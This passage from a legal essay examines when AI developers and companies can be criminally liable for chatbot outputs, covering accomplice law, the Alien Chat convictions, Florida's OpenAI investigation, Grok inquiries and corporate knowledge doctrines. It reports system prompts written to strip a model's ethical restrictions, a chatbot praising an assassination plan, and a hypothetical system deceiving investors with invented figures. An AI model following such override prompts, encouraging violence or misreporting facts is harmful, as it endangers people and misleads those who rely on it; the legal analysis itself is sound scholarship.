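The prosecution of the delivery company FedEx ended differently. In 2014 the same department charged it with conspiring to distribute controlled drugs for online pharmacies, which sold them to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. Prosecutors alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned FedEx that this was illegal, and that it had kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning that their owners had been arrested or convicted. Its rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial, and the government dropped the case after four days without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally. He had also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with the company regularly and had never told it to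 stop shipping for any pharmacy.

Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it was useful mainly to criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them. Backpage's editing helped only people advertising illegal services, whereas FedEx gave the pharmacies the same delivery service as its other customers. Like FedEx, a company offering a general-purpose chatbot has mostly law-abiding customers and a business that does not depend on crime. But the chatbot's replies can be far more detailed, and far better tailored to one person's plan, than a courier's help.

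When software tailors a reply, the detail in it is not evidence of what anyone at the company knew, so it does not show that the developer wanted the crime to happen. Detail counted against Backpage because an employee who rewrites an ad has read it and understands what it is for.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and that providing a generic service that bad actors misuse does not meet that standard. This was a civil case under an anti-terrorism statute, but if indifference is not enough for damages, it is hard to see how it could be enough for a murder conviction.

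A chatbot developer can't rely on everything in that judgment, because Islamic State wrote its own posts, whereas the advice in the attack example came from the developer's system. This makes it easier to argue that the developer actively helped the killer, but not to prove that anyone there intended to.

The Justice Department has since signalled restraint. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that developers of neutral tools should not generally be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was discussing digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but he described the law as "technology neutral". The speech does not bind courts or state prosecutors.

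English law is harder on suppliers who know what a customer is about to do. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would take the risk, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction as an accomplice. Mr Justice Devlin said that a person who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if they care only about the money. FedEx might therefore have fared worse in England. But a developer's staff usually know only that some of their users are dangerous, whereas the weighbridge operator knew what the driver was going to do.

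The legal position could change once an employee has read the conversation. In February 2026 an attack in British Columbia killed eight people. According to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, which draws partly on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the alleged shooter had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged the account, and worried staff considered telling the police, but the company decided not to. It banned the account months before the attack, and the alleged shooter opened another.

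Those facts are troubling, but they do not make OpenAI's staff accomplices. Banning a user does not help that user commit a crime, and people generally have no duty to report a crime someone else might commit. The case against an employee would be much stronger if they had read a definite plan to kill and deliberately let the chatbot keep answering questions about it.

### The Alien Chat convictions

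The two developers in Shanghai ran Alien Chat, an app that offered young people companionship with AI characters. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) sets out the trial court's findings. From May 2023, the defendants and others built the app on a language model from abroad. To overcome the model's ethical restrictions, they wrote system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. They released the app in June and promoted it with a chart of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, the defendants wrote in the prompts that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that the model "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law".

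The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and it took in 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000). Examiners randomly sampled 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of their 12,495 chats (29%) as obscene. Those chats involved 141 of the 150 users. Since the sample covered only paying users, it may overstate the share of obscene chats across the whole app.

Police arrested the pair in April 2024 after a user complained. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed. According to HaystackID, their defence was that they had changed the prompts to make the conversations livelier and more emotionally satisfying, and that the foreign models were prone to explicit replies anyway. The defence asked for an experiment to test whether the same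 prompts necessarily led to pornographic content. In May 2026 the appeal court heard an expert it had chosen, mainly on technical questions such as whether large models have obvious defects, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026).

In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged. Police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed about the right charge (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*). The police recommended a charge of producing the material, the prosecutors charged the pair with disseminating it, and the trial court convicted them of producing it.

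The disagreement is about whose act the output was. If the developers produced the chats, the model was their tool. If they only disseminated them, the model or the user could have originated the words, and the developers' crime was supplying them to customers. Convicting the developers of both production and dissemination makes the choice between these descriptions less important. It also weakens the defence argument about the foreign models, because a person can knowingly sell obscene material without having caused anyone to write it.

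The court convicted the developers as principals, so their guilt did not depend on a user's. Yan Erpeng, a law professor whom HaystackID cites, doubts that developers who merely "help" should be punished when the users they helped face no charge. That would be a good objection if the developers were accomplices.

The case was much easier to prosecute than one in which nobody wanted the output, because prosecutors had written evidence of what the defendants wanted. They did not need to show that the defendants had read any particular chat, just as they would not need to show that a publisher who ordered and sold obscene books had opened every copy. If the developers had instead told the model to refuse sexual requests and it had produced the same 3,618 chats, the sample would have been good evidence of how the system behaved but poor evidence of what its developers wanted, at least until somebody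 showed them the figures. Britain and the US would rarely prosecute anyone over explicit text chats between adults and a chatbot, but a developer who wrote similar instructions for content that is illegal there would be in much the same position.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said that Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use, and what time he would encounter more people on campus. NPR reports that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence in Ikner's case.

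Uthmeier argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office cited Florida's law on principals, a term that in Florida includes accomplices. Under that law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that is at least attempted is as responsible as the person who carries it out.

The Florida Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials for March 2024 to April 2026 on dealing with users who threaten to harm themselves or others, cooperating with the police, and reporting crimes. It also demanded organisation charts showing executives and senior managers on three dates, lists of everyone working on ChatGPT on those dates, and OpenAI's public statements about the shooting.

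OpenAI denied responsibility. A spokeswoman quoted in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company said it had contacted the police about the account after the shooting and was cooperating with the investigation.

A person who had sent ChatGPT's messages might not be guilty of murder, because Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime be committed. A gun shop assistant does not become a murderer just by answering a question about ammunition, but may well be one if he knows that the customer is about to open fire on a campus and helps for that reason. The person's guilt would therefore depend on what Ikner had revealed. OpenAI's point that the answers were factual is weaker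 than it sounds, since facts can help a killer as much as encouragement can.

Even if a person in ChatGPT's place would have been guilty, ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors must also show that its messages count as OpenAI's own act. That is plausible for a chatbot that the company itself hosts. OpenAI might invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide and can block inconsistent state laws. But HaystackID notes that courts and scholars increasingly question whether section 230 covers text written by a company's own AI system.

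Intent is the hardest step to prove. At his press conference, Uthmeier imagined a person "on the other end of that screen", who would have read and understood Ikner's messages. Nothing his office announced suggests that anyone at OpenAI had read them before the shooting. The comparison therefore assumes what Florida has to prove, namely that a person knew what Ikner was planning and meant to help.

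Uthmeier seemed to recognise the problem. He said he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable and that investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". He added that people should be held accountable if they knew such dangerous behaviour might happen and still put profit first. That describes recklessness, which is closer to the case against Ford than to the case against Backpage. It might support a manslaughter charge, but prosecutors would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had caused deaths that a gunman chose to inflict. "Should have done" describes negligence, which is not enough to make anyone an accomplice to murder. The state still needs to find a person with the necessary fault, so its demand for organisation charts and staff lists makes sense.

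The investigation was still under way in September 2026, when Uthmeier also called for new legislation (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Civil claims have moved faster. Uthmeier sued OpenAI on 1 June and made a further request in that case in September (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In October, a woman injured in the shooting filed her own federal lawsuit (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Florida had charged OpenAI or any of its staff with a crime.

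### The Grok investigations

The closest parallel is in Paris, where prosecutors were already investigating the social media platform X over alleged abuse of its algorithms. They widened the case after Grok, a chatbot that users can address on X, produced sexualised images of women and children. French police searched X's Paris office in February 2026 with help from Europol. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covered Holocaust denial by the chatbot.

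Paris prosecutors summoned Elon Musk to an interview on 20 April, but he did not attend. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the case passed to investigating judges on 7 May. The suspected offences include creating sexual deepfakes and complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that requires serious or consistent evidence but is not a finding of guilt. Musk has dismissed the original accusations as politically motivated. In late August the deputy prosecutor Johanna Brousse was still calling for him to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

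French law, like English and American law, requires an accomplice to help knowingly. But the Paris prosecutors have some advantages over Florida's. An image can be illegal in itself, so they do not have to connect Grok to a later act of violence. The public scandal over the images also makes it much easier to show when the company's managers found out. If they then left the feature running for users they knew were making illegal images, they could not say, as OpenAI can, that they learned of the problem only after the harm was done. HaystackID reports that X promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal, but that the restriction did not cover the separate Grok app and website.

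Most of the other inquiries into Grok are not criminal. Britain is investigating under its online safety rules, and Canada has found a breach of privacy law (Weisberger, 2026, *Elon Musk’s legal problems have gone international, so naturally he’s doing politics*). California's attorney general is examining whether the deepfakes broke state law, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. A regulator can often act without proving that any individual wanted the images or knew about them.

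### When a guilty executive makes the company guilty

In the UK, when a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority, section 250 now makes the company guilty too. Suppose the finance chief in the investor example reads test results showing that the system invents profit figures in one email out of 50, but puts it in charge of investor relations anyway because the emails bring in money. Using the system this way is reckless, and communicating with investors is part of the finance chief's job, so both the finance chief and the company could be guilty under section 89.

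However, the manager must have committed the whole offence, not just had the guilty state of mind. A court would probably accept that a finance chief who set the system to work had made its false statements, much as if they had told an assistant to send them. It would be less likely to accept this of another director who only heard about the test results and did nothing.

| What happened inside the company | Is an individual guilty? | Is the company guilty under section 250? |
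|---|---|---|
| The finance chief saw that the system invented figures and put it to work anyway | Yes, of making reckless false statements | Yes |
| A junior analyst secretly told the system to inflate the figures | Yes, the analyst | No, though it would be under the American rule |
| The head of operations read the attacker's plan and chose to leave the chatbot answering him | Probably, of encouraging or assisting murder | Yes, if the manager is guilty |
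| Managers were careless about violent users but knew of no particular plan | Not of encouraging murder | Not for that offence |
| Several employees each knew something, but none knew enough to see the danger | Probably not | No |
| Everyone took reasonable care | No | No |

The most troubling of these cases, which may be common at large developers, is when several employees each know part of the facts. For example, one team tests the model, another handles user complaints, and an executive who has seen neither the test results nor the complaints approves the release. Together they may have known enough to make a single person reckless.

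## Adding together what different employees know

Aggregation of knowledge, also called the collective knowledge doctrine, means adding together what different employees know and treating the total as the company's knowledge. It could help a prosecutor who can show that a company's employees together knew all the important facts, but cannot find one employee who knew them all. Some American courts allow it, but English courts do not. The main precedent is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit federal appeals court about a customer's large cash withdrawals.

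### The Bank of New England case

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. James McDonough was a regular customer at a Bank of New England branch. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, he gave a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and took away a single bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

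Failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about its duty and meant to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned on the job, and that its knowledge was also "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

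The judge treated intention differently. The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully if one employee had done so, or if its failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To assess indifference, the jury was to consider, among other things, whether the bank had told its staff about the law and checked that they obeyed it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers, whom prosecutors had accused of aiding the offence.

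On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction on knowledge allowed the jury to convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that companies divide their work into small parts and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of what the people running those parts know. The court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company organised in this way.

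The decision is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests for convicting a company whose employees are all innocent. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis 2019) and *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* (Elliott) both describe a customer who divided his business among several tellers, so that none saw the total. But according to the court's opinion, the customer, McDonough, dealt with one teller on each visit and received the cash in one lump. A former teller also testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed this testimony, the bank was guilty under ordinary *respondeat superior*, without any need to combine what different employees knew. Murphy was acquitted, so it is unclear whether the jury believed it.

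### What American courts will add together

A company can make a false statement without any employee lying. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives the example of an employee who certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. If a court adds their knowledge together, it treats the company as having known both what it certified and the facts that made the certificate false.

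Some courts in criminal cases have accepted this much, including federal trial courts in Pennsylvania in 1990 and California in 2015. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to do so in 2010, in a civil case about false claims for government money. Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have adopted the doctrine, while Diamantis writes that most are unfriendly to it. There are few cases, and aggregation has rarely decided the result, so the count depends largely on how much weight one gives to courts' passing remarks.

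Courts have generally refused to establish intent by combining what different employees know. In the Pennsylvania case, concerning LBS Bank, the judge accepted aggregated knowledge but said that specific intent could not be aggregated in the same way. In 2003 another federal appeals court declined to combine pieces of "innocent" knowledge into a guilty state of mind. So the company in the conflict-of-interest example might know that its certificate was false, but it would not be guilty of wilfully deceiving the government, because nobody meant to deceive.

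The California case is harder to classify. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people. Prosecutors told the grand jury that it could charge the company with wilfully breaking safety rules on the basis of what all its employees had done. The company objected that no court had ever combined the intent of different employees. The judge let the charges stand, reasoning that employees who knew of a safety duty and disregarded it could together show that the company had acted wilfully. Some lawyers took this as an acceptance of collective intent, but Nyquist and colleagues point out that the judge later told the trial jury that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. The jury still convicted the company of several safety offences.

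Knowledge scattered among employees can also be evidence of wilful blindness. Under US Supreme Court case law, a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. If reports of problems with a product always reach an executive's subordinates but never the executive, who would have to act on them, a jury might infer that the executive arranged this. Courts hearing civil claims about government money have accepted that a company might be deliberately indifferent to the truth if its structure kept it from learning the facts.

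It is harder to say that the company itself was willfully blind when no individual was. Elliott finds the idea contradictory, since the company would have to know what it was doing wrong while avoiding that knowledge. Diamantis adds that the usual rule covers people who keep themselves ignorant, not an executive who keeps two departments ignorant by stopping them from talking to each other.

The US Justice Department has become less keen on these theories. In June 2025, Galeotti said in *Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks* that prosecutors of foreign bribery should focus on the misconduct of individuals "rather than collective knowledge theories". In December, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Leadership Talks FCPA White Collar Enforcement*, he said that charging a company over knowledge spread across many employees may be improper. He and the deputy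 attorney general, Todd Blanche, also said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they have enough evidence to charge an individual too.

Nyquist and colleagues, whose law firm defends companies, warned in March 2026 against relying on this. Galeotti had left room for exceptions, and a later administration may still have time to prosecute conduct that this one ignores.

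### Why English courts refuse to add

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody had checked them, and the captain had no reliable way to tell whether they were shut. Later that year, in a challenge to a coroner's ruling, the High Court considered whether the faults of several people could add up to manslaughter by the ferry company. Lord Justice Bingham thought they could not, because evidence against one person does not strengthen the case against another, and he saw no reason to treat a company differently. When the company stood trial for manslaughter in 1990, the judge directed the jury to acquit it.

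English judges have taken the same view of knowledge. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), a civil fraud case, the owner of a bungalow knew it had serious defects, and an agent who did not know about them made a false statement to the buyer. The trial judge, Mr Justice Devlin, held that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed there was no fraud.

This follows from the identification doctrine. If the company's mind is the mind of a particular person who directs it, the company does not know all the facts when two directors each know half of them. The senior-manager rule has not changed this, because if two managers each know only half the facts, neither has committed an offence.

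Parliament has made an exception for deaths. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but the prosecution does not have to identify a guilty individual.

Canada has a broader rule for all negligence offences. Under section 22.1 of its Criminal Code, prosecutors can combine what two or more employees did or failed to do if one person who had done all of it would have been guilty. They must also show that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers together, fell markedly below the standard of care that could have prevented the offence. CIPPIC's *When AI Kills*, a Canadian analysis of companies' liability for deaths caused by AI, explains that other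 offences require fault by a senior officer who took part in the crime, directed it or failed to stop it.

CIPPIC describes two companies that pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death, one after an overloaded work platform collapsed on a building site and the other after a mine worker died following exposure to cyanide. Because of these pleas, the cases show little about how far Canadian courts would let a prosecutor combine small failures by many people.

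There is good reason to combine employees' careless conduct more readily than their states of mind. An organisation can fall below a standard of care simply because nobody made sure that one team's warning reached another. Saying that the organisation therefore knew of the danger is a stronger claim, because it may have failed precisely because nobody knew of the danger.

### A tester, a product manager and a lawyer

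In the attack example, suppose that three of the developer's employees each know one relevant fact:

- A tester knows that the chatbot encouraged the user in one out of 200 long test conversations about a planned attack.
- A product manager knows that the company will release the model on 1 March.
- A lawyer knows that such encouragement meets the definition of the conduct part of a serious crime.

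The three never discuss the matter, and the company releases the model on schedule.

If a court adds these facts together, the company knows the failure rate, the release date and the legal definition. By an easy inference, it also knows that it is about to release a model that will sometimes produce unlawful outputs. That knowledge is damaging, but it does not include the man who later killed two people or anything the chatbot told him.

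Suppose, for example, that 1,000 users a year have conversations like these and that the chatbot has an independent 0.5% chance of encouraging each of them. The chance that it encourages at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A company can therefore be practically certain that some unlawful output will occur without knowing of any particular one. Similarly, a firm that digs long tunnels may be practically certain that a worker will die one day, without knowing who or meaning to kill anyone. Moreover, most of the users whom the chatbot encourages may never attack anybody, so the company would not know that a murder was going to happen.

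Adding the facts together therefore does not prove the intention or belief needed for encouraging or assisting murder. A court would have to treat the three facts together as an intention, although none of the three employees wanted anyone to be hurt. American courts have generally refused to do that. Wilful blindness would need more evidence, such as an email showing that the product manager avoided asking for the test results because they were probably bad. Even then, the product manager would have been blind to the failure rate, not to this man's plan.

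Aggregation is more useful for offences of recklessness, because recklessness concerns risk, which a failure rate measures. In the investor example, one employee might know that the system invents profit figures in one in 50 emails, and another that nobody reads the emails before they go out. Between them, they know that the company is running a serious risk of misleading investors. But a reckless person also decides to take the risk, and nobody here made that decision with both facts in mind. To convict the company, a court would have to combine one employee's awareness with another's decision, which goes further than the instruction on knowledge in *Bank of New England*.

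The three employees' silence is better evidence of negligence. A competent developer would make sure that whoever approves a release has seen the test results. A Canadian prosecutor could combine the three employees' failures in a charge of criminal negligence causing death, and an English one could consider corporate manslaughter. Both would still face the problem of causation.

### Convicting a company when nobody is guilty

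Aggregation can make a company guilty of a crime that requires knowledge even though every employee is innocent. Elliott gives the example of a tax firm that files a false return. The employee who files it thinks it is accurate. A colleague knows it is false but is off sick that day. On a broad version of the doctrine, the firm has knowingly filed a false return, though most people would call it a mistake. Diamantis quotes the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who object that this punishes simple negligence under statutes in which Congress required knowledge.

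Defenders of aggregation reply that a company should not be able to escape conviction by dividing up information. Diamantis imagines a fatal gas explosion at a company whose office staff knew the safety rules and whose field staff knew how the pipeline was running. The two departments used to talk to each other until an executive worried about prosecution stopped them. Nobody knew that the company was breaking the rules, but it would be strange to treat the company as innocently ignorant.

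Alexander Sarch would add employees' knowledge together only in cases of this kind. Gould (2024), in *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes*, describes Sarch's proposal for English law with the example of a company that sends a false report to a regulator. Several employees have information that, put together, would show that the report is false, but senior managers have deliberately kept them from sharing it. In the attack example, Sarch's rule would apply if an executive had told the testers never to send failure rates to the lawyers or the release team, so that nobody would have all the information.

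This largely answers the objection about innocent staff, because there is always a blameworthy manager. However, a company that is merely disorganised escapes liability, as the developer would if its three employees had never met. The proposal also fits badly with section 250, because Sarch's manager has arranged matters so that nobody commits an offence. English courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a prosecutor would struggle to persuade them to read aggregation into it.

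Elliott would examine the company's systems instead of looking for a scheming manager. The essay draws on management cybernetics, which the British academic Stafford Beer founded to study how large organisations regulate themselves. One part of a company does the work and another regulates it. The regulating part cannot take in everything, so somebody has to decide what information it uses. A thermostat reduces every possible temperature to "too hot" or "too cold". A bank whose reporting rules cover only single transactions above $10,000 will miss a customer who splits a large sum into smaller ones. Elliott thinks that courts should add up employees' knowledge when the regulating part was too crude to pick up what the law required.

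The tax firm would escape conviction under this test if it required employees to report false information and they normally did. The developer would escape if testers normally sent their results to whoever approved releases and this one report had failed to arrive, but not if it had never set up a channel for sending them. Where the law does not specify what a company has to monitor, Elliott suggests looking at other firms' practices, how often the same kind of crime went undetected, and how easily the company could have changed its systems to detect it.

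These are sensible ways to judge whether a company is badly run. But Elliott accepts that they are not meant to prove that the company had a human-like mental state, and it is hard to see why bad organisation should satisfy a statute that requires knowledge. If bad organisation deserves punishment in itself, a legislature can create an offence for it, as the UK Parliament did with corporate manslaughter.

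### Knowledge is too easy to find in a large company

A developer's thousands of employees know an enormous number of facts between them, and after a disaster a prosecutor can usually find a few that would have given warning of it. In a 1992 insurance case, a federal judge warned that attributing every employee's knowledge to the company "would likely paralyze a corporation".

Diamantis thinks the problem is worse than this, because courts attribute to the company both the facts its employees know and whatever follows from them. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 can work out that they have less than five dollars, but doesn't know it until they add the amounts. Similarly, two tellers at different branches might each pay the same customer $5,500, while a third employee knows about the $10,000 limit. Together they have enough information to work out that the bank must file a report,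 but nobody has done so.

Diamantis proposes that a company should count as knowing whatever any employee knows on the job, plus any conclusion close enough to what its employees collectively know. Closeness depends on effort and obviousness. Effort is the cost of a system that would gather the information and put some employee in a position to draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the proportion of similar companies that have such a system. To distinguish this from negligence, Diamantis would require that the conclusion took relatively little effort and that a large majority of similar companies could have drawn it.

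Under this test, the developer in the attack example would probably count as knowing that its new model sometimes encouraged would-be killers. The person who approves the release could learn of the tester's results and the lawyer's advice in a single meeting, and many developers presumably hold one. Discovering this man's plan would have been much harder, because the company would have had to find it among millions of conversations.

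In a young industry, this test could let one company's carelessness help to excuse another's, because the conclusion would not be obvious if most developers kept their testers and lawyers apart. It also remains a test of what the company should have worked out. Diamantis points out that criminal law already treats wilful blindness as knowledge because the two are equally blameworthy. But a wilfully blind person at least suspects the truth, whereas a company could meet this test without anyone there suspecting anything.

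### Putting a number on corporate knowledge

Under Diamantis's test, courts would rely on expert witnesses to assess effort and obviousness. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a formula for a similar test, in which a company's knowledge of a fact depends on how quickly and reliably its people and computer systems could establish it. This counts the company's technology as part of its mind, which is itself controversial.

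The formula applies to a search procedure, such as looking through the company's emails and having a language model summarise what turns up. Such a search can miss a document (retrieval error, *r*), the model can invent something (generation error, *g*), and the final check can go wrong (verification error, *v*). If these errors are independent of one another, then:

total error = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

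The procedure's score also depends on its expected cost, such as the time it takes, *T*, relative to a reference time, *τ*, that suits the context:

score = (1 − total error) ÷ (1 + *T*/*τ*)

The company's own score for a fact is the best score of any procedure available to it. If that score reaches a threshold, *θ*, the company counts as knowing the fact. Perrier also defines a capacity index as the share of legally important facts, weighted by importance, for which the company's score reaches the threshold.

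Perrier then matches these quantities to the legal kinds of fault. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a search that met the threshold, and constructive knowledge (it ought to have known) if it could have run one but did not. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a check that needed few resources and was almost infallible. It is reckless if it relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that it was unreliable, and negligent if it let its capacity index stay low for serious risks.

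Perrier illustrated the idea with a toy simulation of two companies that had the same 62 invented documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. LegacyCorp searched the documents by keyword, while ModernCorp searched them by meaning and had an OpenAI model check the results. On four legal questions, LegacyCorp scored 0.63, 0, 0 and 0.62, and ModernCorp scored 0.83 every time. With the threshold at 0.7, ModernCorp counted as knowing all four facts and LegacyCorp counted as knowing none.

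LegacyCorp scored zero when its keywords missed documents it needed. On the other two questions, it found everything but fell short because it took about six seconds instead of two. The published scores imply a reference time of 10 seconds, so even a perfect search falls below the threshold if it takes longer than about 4.3 seconds. No court would call a company ignorant of a fact because it needed six seconds to look it up. Perrier also reports that ModernCorp's advantage grew as the number of documents rose to 1,000, but the simulation assumed search speeds that would produce this result. A court using the formula would have to choose the reference time and the threshold, so it would still have to decide how much effort to expect of the company.

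The emphasis on measuring error is more useful, though a single error rate can mislead. Suppose the developer in the attack example can scan 10 million conversations almost instantly, and 100 of them contain a real plan to kill. The scan catches 99% of the real plans and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, so it is right 99% of the time. But it would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations along with 99 real plans, and only about one flagged conversation in 1,000 would contain a real plan. The developer could be fairly sure that a few of its users were planning murders, but it would not know which ones until somebody read the flagged conversations.

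## Treating the AI system as the company's employee or as part of its mind

Combining what employees know doesn't help a prosecutor when none of them knows anything useful. In the investor example, the system may have access to the true profit figures and send out more favorable ones, while everyone at the company assumes that the emails are accurate. Four proposals would let a court treat the system's conduct as the company's own, and two of them would also attribute to the company what the system "knew" or "intended".

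### The AI system as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis starts from the American rule that a company is liable for its employees' crimes. A company that replaces its sales team with software does the same business but has fewer employees whose crimes it can be liable for. Diamantis would therefore treat some algorithms as employees. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The company is then liable for what the algorithm does, as it would be for a human employee.

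Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* quotes an earlier paper in which Diamantis defines control broadly, as the power to design an algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. Many companies have at least one of these powers over the same system, so Diamantis also requires that the company benefit from the system. Even so, a bank that rents a model and the developer that hosts it could both qualify as its employer.

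In the investor example, the company can switch the system off and gains from every new investor, so it counts as the system's employer. An American prosecutor would argue that the system knew the statements were false and made them to win investments, and *respondeat superior* would make the company guilty. An English prosecutor would gain very little from treating the system as an employee, because under *Tesco* an ordinary employee's fault is not the company's. Parliament would have to change the rules on how senior an employee must be for their fault to count as the company's, as well as the rules on AI.

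The main objection is that *respondeat superior* passes an employee's guilt to the company, and an AI system has no guilt to pass on. Weigend argues that a robot's actions are not blameworthy in the way human decisions can be. Transferring responsibility would work only if the harmful act alone were enough for criminal liability, which is hard to reconcile with European ideas of criminal justice.

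When a chatbot encourages a crime, a prosecutor would be missing a human sender to charge as an accessory. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes such a case. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin. The chatbot replied, "I'm impressed." When he said he planned to kill the Queen, it answered, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him with a crossbow on royal grounds. Krook thinks a person who had sent those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the court thought it could be enough to say "oh goody" to a man who announces that he is going to kill your wife.

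But the husband who says "oh goody" understands what he has heard and wants it to happen. If the chatbot Sarai would have praised almost any plan, including one to learn the piano, its praise is weak evidence that it intended a killing. Calling it the company's employee would not show that it had that intent.

### The AI system as part of the company's mind

Diamantis had earlier proposed a different approach in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), which borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always carries it and trusts it without thinking. In their view, he believed the museum was at that address even before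 he looked, just as someone with a good memory would have.

Diamantis argues that a company that relies on its computer systems in a similar way can know what is stored on them and intend what they decide. Perrier's formula for corporate knowledge builds on this idea. This approach avoids Weigend's objection because it does not treat the system as a separate wrongdoer whose guilt must be transferred to the company.

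Suppose the accounts database in the investor example shows a £10m loss, and the system reads it before telling investors that the company made £40m. The company would then have known that the statement was false and would have intended to win the investment, which is enough for a conviction under section 89.

An English court might find this idea somewhat familiar. Under *Tesco*, a delegate with full discretion acts as the company, and a system that runs investor relations without instructions looks rather like such a delegate. However, Lord Reid was talking about living persons.

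The comparison with Otto is also weaker than it looks, because Otto reads his notebook and acts on it, whereas people in the investor example rely on the system to write emails and never ask it how much money the company made. The company's accounts also show a loss while the sent emails show a profit. If both are part of the company's mind, it believes two incompatible things, and the court still has to decide which belief counts. A company with a badly kept database would have the same contradiction without having deceived anyone.

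### Reading a company's purposes from its systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant looks for a mind in the company rather than in the machine. On her theory of "systems intentionality", a company reveals its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it adopts. If a company sets up a procedure that can only work by overcharging customers, a court can conclude that the company intends to overcharge them, without identifying the employee who thought of the procedure.

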